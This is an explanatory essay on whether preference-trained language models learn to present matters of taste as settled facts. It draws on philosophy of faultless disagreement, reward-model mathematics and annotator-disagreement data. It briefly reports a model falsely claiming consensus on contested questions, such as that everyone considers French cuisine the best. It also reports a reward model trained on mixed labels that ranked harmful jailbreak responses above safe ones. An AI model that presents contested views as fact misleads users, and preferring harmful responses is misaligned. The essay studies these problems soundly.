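# Do preference-trained models learn to present matters of taste as matters of fact?

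## What it means to present a taste as a fact

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn much of how they answer from annotators, people who read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Some of these prompts have no correct answer. For example, MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 such comparisons, contains the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response listed factors to consider, beginning with style, in 356 words. The other said in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) list this pair among the cases where annotators disagreed about which response was better. They attribute the disagreement to length.

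The example involves two matters of taste: whether gold is better than silver, and whether a 53-word response is better than a 356-word one. Neither response ranked one metal above the other. A model that answered "Gold is better" would have presented a taste as a fact. The open question is whether training on such comparisons makes models more likely to answer that way.

### Four kinds of question

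"What is the capital of Mauritania?" is a settled question. Nearly all informed people accept the answer, Nouakchott, and anyone who says otherwise is wrong. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes the test question "What was the primary cause of the Bronze Age collapse?" This question also concerns a fact, but people who know the evidence still disagree about the answer. Some of them must be mistaken, and better evidence could show which.

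"Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", an example from *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), is a value question. More facts about the criticism would help, but two people with the same facts can still disagree because they hold managers to different standards. Philosophers dispute whether one of them must then be mistaken. The necklace is a matter of taste, meaning that people can disagree about it without anyone being mistaken. The Bronze Age, the manager and the necklace all count as contested questions because informed people disagree about them, whether from incomplete evidence, values or taste.

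Real questions are seldom purely matters of taste or purely matters of fact. The rubric in *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) counts a query as subjective if it calls for a judgment of taste or value, with words like "best" or "should", and gives no criteria. "Which smartphone is the best right now?" is subjective by this test, while a question about the battery capacity of an iPhone 13 is factual. The smartphone question becomes factual too if it specifies a criterion, such as the longest battery life. The necklace question also has factual parts, since gold costs more and silver tarnishes. A good answer can state both as facts and leave the choice to the asker.

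### Disagreement without error

*Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) traces the term "faultless disagreement" to the philosopher Max Kölbel. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel defines it as a situation in which one thinker believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes the reverse. Both know the work and have thought about it, and each may well hold exactly the view she ought to hold.

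Kölbel then gives a short proof that this cannot happen. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he is not, Olivia does. So if believing something untrue is always a mistake, one of them has made a mistake. The same reasoning applies to disputes about whether sardines are tasty and about how many people are in a room, although people drop the argument about sardines and recount the people in the room.

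One response is to accept the proof and insist that Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Another is to say that each woman is only reporting her own preference, so they do not disagree. Kölbel objects that a person can look back and conclude "I did prefer Matisse, but he isn't better", which would make no sense if believing that Matisse is better were the same as believing that one prefers him. Kölbel instead proposes that truth is relative. On this view, a belief is a mistake only if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective, and perspectives on sardines can differ. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, replies that truth need not be relative, because the kind of faultlessness found in taste disputes is compatible with an ordinary realist account of what the disputed sentences mean.

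Experiments have not settled which standard ordinary speakers use to judge an old taste claim. Kneer (2021), in *Predicates of personal taste*, ran three experiments with over 740 participants, and the results fit the view that people use the standard the speaker had when making the claim. *A Direction Effect on Taste Predicates* reports no clear preference between that standard and the one that applies when people look back at the claim.

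We can test a model's wording without settling this dispute. *Alethic Pluralism* separates two kinds of fault: a flaw in how someone reached a judgment, and a judgment that is not true. Even a philosopher who thinks that either Olivia or Felicity believes something untrue can grant that neither overlooked anything or reasoned badly. The test only requires that neither person be at fault in this weaker sense. A flat "Gold is better" wrongly suggests to someone who prefers silver that they have missed something.

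A harder objection is that some tastes are better than others. Hume made the classic case for this in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns that the essay's old vocabulary invites conflicting readings. Hume first gives the argument that all tastes are equal. On this view, "a thousand different sentiments, excited by the same object, are all right", because a sentiment doesn't describe anything in the object and so can't get it wrong. But then he says that anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton would sound like someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. He also retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects leather and the other iron, and everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and a key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

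Some people do perceive more than others, then, and Hume's standard is the joint verdict of critics with good sense, a delicate palate, practice, wide comparison and no prejudice. But Hume thinks some differences can't be settled by any critic. A reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume calls such differences "entirely blameless on both sides". Ordinary vocabulary reflects the same gradation. *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)* (2026) notes that linguists distinguish "tasty", which depends only on the speaker's preferences, from words like "elegant", which also depend on shared standards.

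If Hume is right about this much, questions of taste vary in contestedness, meaning how far informed people disagree about them. Researchers can measure this where they know how such people's opinions divide. Contestedness is near zero for Milton against Ogilby and presumably much higher for gold against silver, so a chatbot that answered both with "it depends on your taste" would be misleading about Milton.

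### Doubt about the answer and disagreement among people

Uncertainty about an answer is different from disagreement over it. A speaker may be unsure of the capital of Mauritania, which no informed person disputes, yet certain that people disagree about the best cuisine. English makes the two easy to confuse because a hedge can signal either doubt or dependence on the person. "Perhaps gold" can mean that the speaker does not know or that the answer varies from person to person.

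*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which tested a technique for shifting a model's internal activity toward truthful answers, contains some extreme examples. Asked who is unambiguously the greatest basketball player of all time, the unmodified model answered that Michael Jordan unambiguously is. The reference answer was that people would disagree. The model also answered that everyone considers French cuisine to be the best. The technique turned five of nine such answers from false to true. These are trick questions whose wording presupposes a consensus, and the model is old. Still, the answers show that a claim about taste can be factually false, since not everyone considers French cuisine the best, however good it is.

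Calibration usually means how well a speaker's stated confidence matches how often the speaker is right. Contested questions need another measure, which is how well the disagreement a model conveys matches the disagreement that exists. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Training data often lack the record of disagreement needed for the second. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) notes that early work on subjective texts typically reduced people's differing judgments to a single label by majority vote. This method gives a text the same label whether people split six to four or agree unanimously.

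### The hypothesis as a chain

Preference training starts from a model that has learned to continue text and, usually, to follow instructions. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one in each pair. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives higher scores to the kind of response that people chose (the next section gives the formula). The developer then adjusts the language model until its responses get high scores. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

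The hypothesis that this teaches models to misjudge contestedness consists of four claims:

1. The data pool two kinds of judgment. An annotator may choose a response because it is correct or because it is pleasing, and the recorded choice looks the same.
2. The reward model does not separate them. It learns one score for both.
3. The trained model carries the confusion into its wording, so that its answers about taste sound like its answers about fact.
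4. Readers take the wording at face value.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators' ratings of a response's correctness agreed almost perfectly with their ratings of its overall quality. That fits the claim about pooling, but annotators may simply like responses that are correct. Taste has affected their judgment of fact only if they also call responses correct because they like them. The third claim could also be false. If annotators happened to like hearing "it depends" about necklaces and a firm answer about capitals, a single blended score could teach a model to answer both kinds of question appropriately.

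The chain also doesn't determine the direction of the error. A model shows false confidence when it presents one side of a contested question as settled, as in "Gold is the better gift," and false balance when it presents a settled question as contested, for instance by adding that opinions differ on the capital of Mauritania. Correcting one error can cause the other, so a fair test has to look for both. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, which describes automated audits of language models, examines hedging on both controversial and settled topics. For contested questions, it assumes that a well-calibrated model would hedge at least 67% of its answers, and it flags models that hedge less. This threshold is a convention, and counting hedges doesn't distinguish doubt from disagreement. But testing both kinds of topic would still expose a model that hedged everything,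 which would look good if tested only on contested topics.

### How readers take an unmarked sentence

"Gold is better" has no marker of certainty, such as "certainly" or "without doubt", so treating it as a claim of fact requires some evidence that readers hear unmarked sentences as confident. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gathered such evidence in *Relying on the Unreliable*, using a trivia game with 25 participants in the United States. Each participant saw 106 items about the capitals of countries that few people can place, with the opening words of a reply from an AI agent named Marvin, such as "I think it's..." The reply broke off before the answer, so participants had little except the wording to judge it by. They chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

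They relied on emphatic replies ("I'm certain it's") 89.4% of the time, plain replies with no marker of confidence 86.3% of the time, and hedged replies 9.5% of the time. Emphasis therefore increased reliance very little. Mild qualification lowered it much more, to 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 44% for "I think it's".

Zhou and colleagues then had new groups of 25 play 50 rounds with feedback, to test how a badly calibrated agent affects its users over time. In this game at least, overconfidence harmed participants' decisions for longer than excessive hedging did. When Marvin was emphatic about five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, participants made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time afterwards, even though Marvin's wording had become reliable. When Marvin instead hedged five correct answers, participants did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered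 to 98%.

The main result also holds outside English, with variations. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese and gave each person 30 geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Participants relied on emphatic replies about 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese, and on plain replies even more often. They also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, perhaps because they discounted hedges that politeness requires anyway.

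Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, instead asked native speakers of seven languages how sure the model seemed to be. On this question, Japanese speakers rated emphatic phrases lower than speakers of the other languages did. How confident a reply sounds is evidently not the same as whether a reader will act on it. Speakers of the same language also disagreed, and some gave non-overlapping ranges for the same phrase.

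Adding detail to a message doesn't make it sound less confident, but explicit hedging does. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people rated messages from a partner in a puzzle task. Generic messages scored 85.5 out of 100 for apparent confidence, more descriptive ones scored 85.7, and explicitly hedged ones scored 58.5. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models included no hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers.

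All these studies used tasks with a right answer, such as naming the capital of Palau, but nobody can look up whether gold is better than silver. Readers might take "Gold is better" as one person's opinion, as they would a friend's remark that sardines are tasty. The comparison is weak, though, because a listener can allow for a friend's palate, and a chatbot has none. Cheng and colleagues observe that research on reliance has mostly used verifiable tasks, though people also ask models questions whose answers can't be verified. In two public collections of chatbot conversations, when users asked a personal question about how to understand someone or whether something was right, over 90% of the messages sought a verdict rather than a range of considerations. A question like "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" calls for a yes or a no. Someone who asks it that way may well take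 the reply as settling the matter, but the request alone doesn't show that they will.

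## What theory predicts when correctness and taste share one score

A reward model scores a poem and the name of a president on the same scale. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that modelling preferences, even at best, compresses many dimensions into a single number.

In the standard model, a single score can still preserve the difference between a question that divides people and one that doesn't, because a reward model can record how people divide. When that difference is lost, it is mostly lost just before or just after the reward model is trained.

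### What the gap between two scores records

The standard model comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. It gives every response a strength, and the chance that people choose A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. A reward model's score s is the logarithm of this strength, which turns the formula into

> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer about necklaces would change no prediction, so a high score doesn't show that people agree on an answer. Disagreement can only show up in the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt.

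Training sets the gap between two responses' scores. For each recorded choice, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that choice. Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 60 choose A. Each vote for A pushes the gap up and each vote for B pushes it down, and the push is stronger when the model gave that vote a lower probability. The pushes balance when the model gives A a probability of 60%, which corresponds to a gap of ln(60/40), or 0.405. A 95/5 split gives ln(95/5), or 2.94, and an even split gives zero.

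Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this in general in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that perfectly fits the true distribution of choices recovers the true scores, and therefore the share of people who prefer each response in every pair.

Real data are much sparser than this. The two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied have three to five annotators per pair, so for most pairs a reward model has to estimate how annotators would split from the votes on similar pairs. If it memorises individual votes instead, the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap grows, and the model ends up scoring one person's choice as if it were unanimous. Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models on a single pass through the data to avoid this kind of overfitting.

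### How majority voting widens the gap

Developers commonly reduce the votes on each pair to one majority verdict before training, a step Zhang and colleagues describe as standard practice. This inflates the majority's share. If 60% of people prefer A, a panel of three picks A 64.8% of the time (all three members prefer A in 21.6% of panels, and exactly two do in 43.2%). The figure rises to 68.3% for panels of five and about 98% for panels of 101. A reward model trained on the verdicts learns these percentages, so the gap between its scores for A and B grows from 0.405 to 0.610 with three annotators and 0.766 with five.

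*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares fitting a model to all the labels with fitting it to majority votes, in a simplified setting where annotators label items independently. The model fitted to all the labels is calibrated, while the one fitted to majority votes learns which label is likelier but exaggerates how much likelier, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of annotators.

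For a question of fact, the same arithmetic makes the majority more accurate than a single annotator. If each annotator is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of five is right 68.3% of the time. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for trusting large groups of moderately reliable judges.

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vote shares work as probabilities in 39 datasets of human labels. On average, the shares were underconfident. In one dataset of 800 pairs, each a short text and a statement, ten people judged whether the statement followed from the text. The vote share differed from the actual rate of correctness by 16.9 percentage points on average. Methods that build a statistical model of the annotators tended to be overconfident.

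When a vote on a factual question splits 60/40, the case for the leading answer tends to be stronger than its 60% share suggests. Majority voting corrects for this by giving the leading answer more weight than its share. It does the same when people split 60/40 on whether they prefer gold or silver, even though that split is the result to report and needs no correction.

Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote doesn't fully solve the problem either. Cheng, Asi and Duchi find that this approach loses its advantage when the assumed model of the annotators is wrong, while majority voting holds up better. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on every individual vote, and these models still treated pairs that divided annotators much like pairs they agreed on.

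### Three jobs an annotator might be doing

The annotators' role determines whether to report how many of them preferred each answer or to choose one answer as better. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three such roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

In the first, *extension*, annotators answer as the developer's staff would if they had the time. The staff can overrule any answer they dislike. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they counted it against prospective annotators if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

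In the second role, annotators supply *evidence* about a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. In the third role, annotators have *authority*. A representative group settles a question much as a small legislature would, and its decision counts because of whom the members represent, whether or not they have special knowledge.

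Judgments of correctness, such as whether a medication dose is right (Coyne's example), count as evidence about facts. The developer should recruit people who know the subject and can expect them to agree. Condorcet's argument makes it defensible to reduce their votes to one verdict.

Coyne's scheme treats different matters of taste differently. It assigns style, such as an excited or a neutral tone, mainly to extension, since no fact settles it and the product belongs to the developer. It assigns offensiveness to evidence, because the votes are meant to measure the spread of opinion in the community, and Coyne therefore prefers a percentage to a single verdict. It assigns political controversies to authority, including whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne grants that who won is a factual question, but holds that the decision to refuse needs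 democratic input.

The necklace prompt falls under several of these headings because it involves style, fact and taste. As for the choice between gold and silver, Coyne argues that votes can't be evidence for the right answer where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter. Votes can still be evidence of how people divide, which a model needs to know to convey the disagreement accurately.

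An annotator's choice of the better response doesn't show which role they took, and the instructions seldom specify one. OpenAI asked its annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that this leaves them to guess whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. Coyne proposes collecting the judgments for each role separately and processing them according to that role. But the argument is about how developers should treat annotators, and Coyne leaves open how many of the faults in trained models come from confusing the roles.

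### How optimisation sharpens a split

Even a reward model with perfect gaps doesn't fix how the language model will answer. In the last step of RLHF, the developer adjusts the language model to earn high scores. With no other constraint, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring response every time, so a 51/49 split becomes all or nothing. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and a number called β sets its size. Xiao and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem, which for two responses amounts to

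> odds of A over B after training = starting odds × exp(gap / β)

The table applies the formula to a starting model that is equally likely to give either response.

| Votes behind the reward model | Gap | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.5 | Odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40, all votes | 0.405 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 60/40, majorities of three | 0.610 | 1.8 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 | about 450 to 1 |
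| 60/40, majorities of five | 0.766 | 2.2 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 | about 2,100 to 1 |
| 95/5, all votes | 2.94 | 19 to 1 | 361 to 1 | about 6 trillion to 1 |

When all votes are counted, β = 1 preserves the original splits. At β = 0.1, a user who asked the question twenty times would probably get the same answer every time or almost every time, whether 60% or 95% of people had preferred it.

Whether β is too low depends on the gaps, because halving β has the same effect as doubling every gap. A developer can therefore raise β to correct gaps that are too wide. After majority votes of five, for example, a β of about 1.9 would restore the 60/40 split. Xiao and colleagues similarly note that β can act as a calibration setting for overfitted reward models. But one value of β applies to every prompt, so it can't widen the gaps for facts while narrowing them for tastes.

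Equal starting odds are also unrealistic. If the starting model favours silver by 9 to 1 and people favour gold by 60 to 40, training at β = 1 leaves silver ahead by 6 to 1. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, a small open model, the starting odds often favoured one response almost entirely. They suspect that length is partly responsible. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word parts, so it tends to fall exponentially as the text gets longer. On that reasoning, a 53-word answer about necklaces would start far ahead of a 356-word one, whichever one people preferred. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which removes the influence of the starting odds and makes the model's frequencies match the split in people's preferences.

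A model that matched how often people hold each preference could still present taste as fact. Given a 60/40 split, it would tell six users in ten that gold is better and the other four that silver is, and none of them would learn that opinions differ unless the answer said so. Preference training favours answers that mention the disagreement only if raters prefer them.

### What pooled choices leave out

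Xiao and colleagues' guarantee that a perfect fit preserves every split assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine what happens when choices don't follow it. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but doesn't reach the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which criterion they applied. A dataset that mixes judgments of correctness and taste without marking which is which has hidden context.

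One of their proofs shows that a gap of zero doesn't determine which option is better on average. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the people value option B at 3 and the other half at −1. In a second, half value it at 1 and half at −3. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so both produce a gap of zero, but B's average value is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

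Annotators who didn't care and chose at random would produce the same gap, as would annotators guessing at a date none of them knew. A reward model trained on the pooled choices therefore can't distinguish between indifference, ignorance and strong disagreement. Distinguishing them requires more information, such as an option to mark ties or a rating of how strongly each annotator feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues try to recover some of this information by training reward models that also predict how much a response's score varies.

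They also work out which response a single score ranks highest when no single score can fit everyone. With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. Their numerical example fits the necklace question if one imagines three answers:

- a flat "Gold is better", worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the other 40%;
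- a short guide to choosing, worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest;
- a refusal to answer, worth 2 to everyone.

The flat answer beats the guide 60% of the time and the refusal 60% of the time. The guide beats the refusal 90% of the time. The Borda counts, which treat each answer as tied with itself, are 0.57 for the flat answer, 0.60 for the guide and 0.33 for the refusal. The guide therefore gets the highest score, although most people prefer the flat answer to it and the flat answer is worth more on average (6 against 2.8). The fitted scores also imply that about 54% of people prefer the guide to the flat answer, when only 40% do.

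Without the refusal in the dataset, the flat answer ranks first again. Whether the reward favours a flat answer or a more qualified one can therefore depend on which other answers the annotators saw. The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wanted flat answers could lower the guide's score by ranking it below the refusal.

None of this matters much if disagreement is just noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the noise has the same distribution for every response and meets a mild technical condition, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Careless slips may fit that assumption, but taste fits it poorly, because one answer can delight some people and annoy others while another leaves everyone mildly content.

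### A toy case: hedging

An invented example shows how pooling could produce the error. Annotators compare a plain answer with a hedged one that is otherwise identical. The hedged answer wins 30% of the time on settled questions, which make up 80% of the prompts, and 70% of the time on contested questions, which make up the other 20%. These annotators reward roughly what a calibrated speaker would do.

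Now suppose the reward model has only one weight for hedging, which it adds to any hedged answer regardless of the question. Across the dataset, hedged answers win 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38% of comparisons, so the best-fitting weight is ln(38/62), or −0.49. With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, the trained model gives about 134 plain answers for every hedged one, on both contested and settled questions. It therefore almost always answers that gold is better without hedging, even though seven in ten annotators preferred the hedged answer.

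The direction of the error depends on the mix of prompts. If 80% of prompts were contested, hedged answers would win 62% of comparisons, and the same procedure would produce a model that hedged even on factual questions, such as the capital of Mauritania. With an even mix of contested and factual prompts, the weight would be zero.

A reward model whose weight on hedging depends on the type of question learns −0.85 for settled questions and +0.85 for contested ones, so it favours neither hedged answers to settled questions nor flat answers to contested ones. Optimisation would still exaggerate small differences in preference. At β = 0.1, the model would hedge about seven times out of eight on a question where hedged answers won 55% of the time, but about one time in eight where they won 45%, though the two questions are nearly equally contested.

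Real reward models read the prompt along with the response, so their design doesn't limit them to a single weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues saw this when they set out to study conflicting criteria in a public dataset from Anthropic. In one part of the dataset, the prompts were mostly ordinary requests, and annotators judged the responses by helpfulness. In the other, the prompts were mostly attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and annotators judged the responses by harmlessness. Reward models trained on both parts together learned to recognise the kind of prompt and apply the matching criterion.

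To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The model trained on the pooled labels scored the harmful response above the safe one in about 25% of pairs, compared with about 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels.

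Theory therefore shows that mixing correctness and taste in one score can teach a model to misjudge how contested a question is, but doesn't have to. Much depends on whether the prompt reveals if the question is about fact or taste. A request for a capital city looks unlike a request for gift advice, so a reward model could plausibly learn to treat them differently. "Which smartphone is the best right now?" is harder because it looks like a factual question.

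Separating factual from contested questions also helps only if annotators prefer hedged answers on contested questions. If hedged answers won 40% of comparisons on those questions, a reward model that distinguished the two kinds perfectly would still penalise hedging on both. A model trained on that reward would then learn false confidence from annotators' choices rather than from pooling the two kinds of question.

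## What annotators disagree about in preference data

A reward model can learn which kinds of question people disagree about only if its training votes show that disagreement. Outsiders could rarely check whether they did, because public preference datasets had either one annotator per pair or a single merged label. Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes behind two of these datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and examined a sample of the disagreements to find their causes.

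### How often annotators split

For MultiPref, 189 annotators compared pairs of responses, with four people on each pair. They either declared a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 annotators in the United States scored responses individually for helpfulness on a five-point scale, with three to five people on each of about 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences by subtraction, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

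A pair of responses has diverging preferences if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs had diverging preferences. Zhang and colleagues also report a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was low for both datasets, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

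It was less common for annotators to strongly prefer opposite responses. This happened in 74 of the 500 MultiPref test pairs (15%) and 69 of the 576 HelpSteer2 test pairs (12%).

These rates depend partly on the number of annotators. Suppose one person in ten would dissent on every pair. Panels of three would then split 27% of the time, panels of four 34% and panels of 25 about 93%, even though opinion is the same in each case. MultiPref's higher rate may therefore be partly due to its fourth annotator.

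A single panel's vote is also weak evidence of how divided people are. If 60% of people prefer response A, a panel of four will vote three to one for A about 35% of the time. If 90% prefer A, it will still do so about 29% of the time.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues based their list of causes on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because disagreement over a pair can have several causes.

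| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is more pleasing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some annotators missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |
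| Safety | Whether safety is a reason to refuse | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to do what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to turn the user down | 20% | 0% |

Annotators disagree most often about style. One user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and annotators had to choose between two pieces of nonsense verse. Another user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and asked what it meant. One response mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, while the other discussed only the absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. Which response is better depends on how much physics the reader knows.

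Other disagreements between annotators came from prompts that could reasonably be read in more than one way. For example, two models were given the prompt "pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One described itself as robust and scalable, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

Errors produce a different kind of disagreement. In one case, annotators split between two wrong answers to a user who wanted an efficient way to find a generator of a certain mathematical group. One response recommended Pollard's rho algorithm, which is best known for factoring numbers, and the other recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes.

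Preference data record a vote for the funnier recipe in the same form as a vote for the answer with the less obvious mistake, which supports the claim that they pool judgments of taste and correctness. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as style and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the annotator disagreements they examined, so treating dissent as noise would mostly discard real differences in what people want. It would also discard some correct objections to false answers.

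The percentages are rough. Even with 100 pairs, sampling error alone means that a measured share of 14% could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 22%, so the two datasets may not really differ in how often errors cause disagreement. To test the categories, three of the researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. They agreed moderately on the exact set of causes (kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2) and somewhat better on a measure that credits partial overlap (0.68 and 0.62). Coders can also see that one response is longer without knowing whether length decided an annotator's vote.

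### What annotators are asked to judge

Some of the mixing of taste and fact starts with the instructions to annotators. The guidelines published in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) have separate scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety. They describe helpfulness as the "overall quality rating", and Zhang and colleagues turned this score into preferences.

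In one worked example in the guidelines, a user asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, "Yes or No". The response "No" gets 4, the top mark, for both correctness and helpfulness. "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" also gets 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness. Anyone who saw only the helpfulness scores couldn't tell whether the second response was slightly wrong or just wordier than the user wanted.

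The correctness scale doesn't isolate truth either. A response gets the top mark only if it also completes the task and includes all necessary detail, so annotators who disagree about how much detail is necessary can disagree about correctness too. Annotators can tick a box if they are unsure of their rating, but the scale has no option for prompts without a correct answer, so someone rating "Gold is better" would have to decide how correct it was. None of the six scales measures whether a response conveys how much people disagree, so annotators' reactions to hedges, which are slightly negative, as a later section shows, can only affect the more general scores.

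These definitions help explain the strong correlation between correctness and overall quality that Zhang and colleagues cite. It was 0.943 in HelpSteer2, up from 0.853 in an earlier version of the dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that almost all the newer responses were coherent, so their helpfulness depended on factual accuracy. But completing the task counts towards both scores, so they would be correlated even if annotators never confused truth with appeal.

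Verbosity, by contrast, had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, although it was the most common cause of disagreement. Both can be true if some annotators prefer long responses and others prefer short ones, because their preferences then cancel out in the average.

According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref's annotators recorded separately which response was more helpful, which was more truthful and which was less harmful, as well as how strongly they preferred one overall. The dataset's official overall label is a majority vote. A developer who uses only that label discards information that could help distinguish a preference for the truer response from a preference for the more appealing one.

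Developers often remove disagreement before training as well. In HelpSteer2's first round of annotation, kappa for helpfulness was 0.465. The team then clarified the guidelines, kept only the three most similar ratings for each response and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the others, which helped raise kappa to 0.706. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples where ratings still differed widely raised it to 0.791. In all, the team and its contractor discarded about half the annotations. They acknowledge that some differences reflect subjectivity or individual preference rather than misunderstanding.

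*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar filter to a successor dataset of over 40,000 pairs. It excluded pairs with large remaining disagreements because the task might be "overly subjective" or annotators might have missed something important. The remaining labels have a kappa of 0.89, partly because the judgments were selected for agreement.

How strongly annotators prefer one response over another can depend on which company manages them. In the same dataset, annotators managed by Scale AI tended to rate one response "better", while those managed by Translated tended to choose "slightly better" or no clear preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators to make stronger judgments, though the two groups also saw different prompts, and Translated's may have been easier.

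### Denser labels in Infinity-Chat

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments per item for part of Infinity-Chat, a set of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. That many judgments is usually enough to distinguish a 60/40 split among annotators from a 90/10 one. For each of 50 prompts, annotators rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of responses, which gave 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons.

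Jiang and colleagues measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which is zero when all 25 annotators choose the same label and highest when they divide evenly among the options. Most of the compared pairs fell towards the high end. For some pairs, annotators divided almost evenly among all the options, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Individual ratings showed a similar spread. They also observe that different people may prefer different responses even when the average ratings are similar, as one would expect if several good responses appeal to different tastes.

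High entropy doesn't always mean that people prefer different responses, because a split between "slightly better" and "much better" raises entropy as much as the same split between two opposing camps. For some analyses, Jiang and colleagues therefore instead used the share of annotators outside the larger camp, counting each tie as half a vote for that camp. If 12 people prefer A, 8 prefer B and 5 call it a tie, disagreement is 42%.

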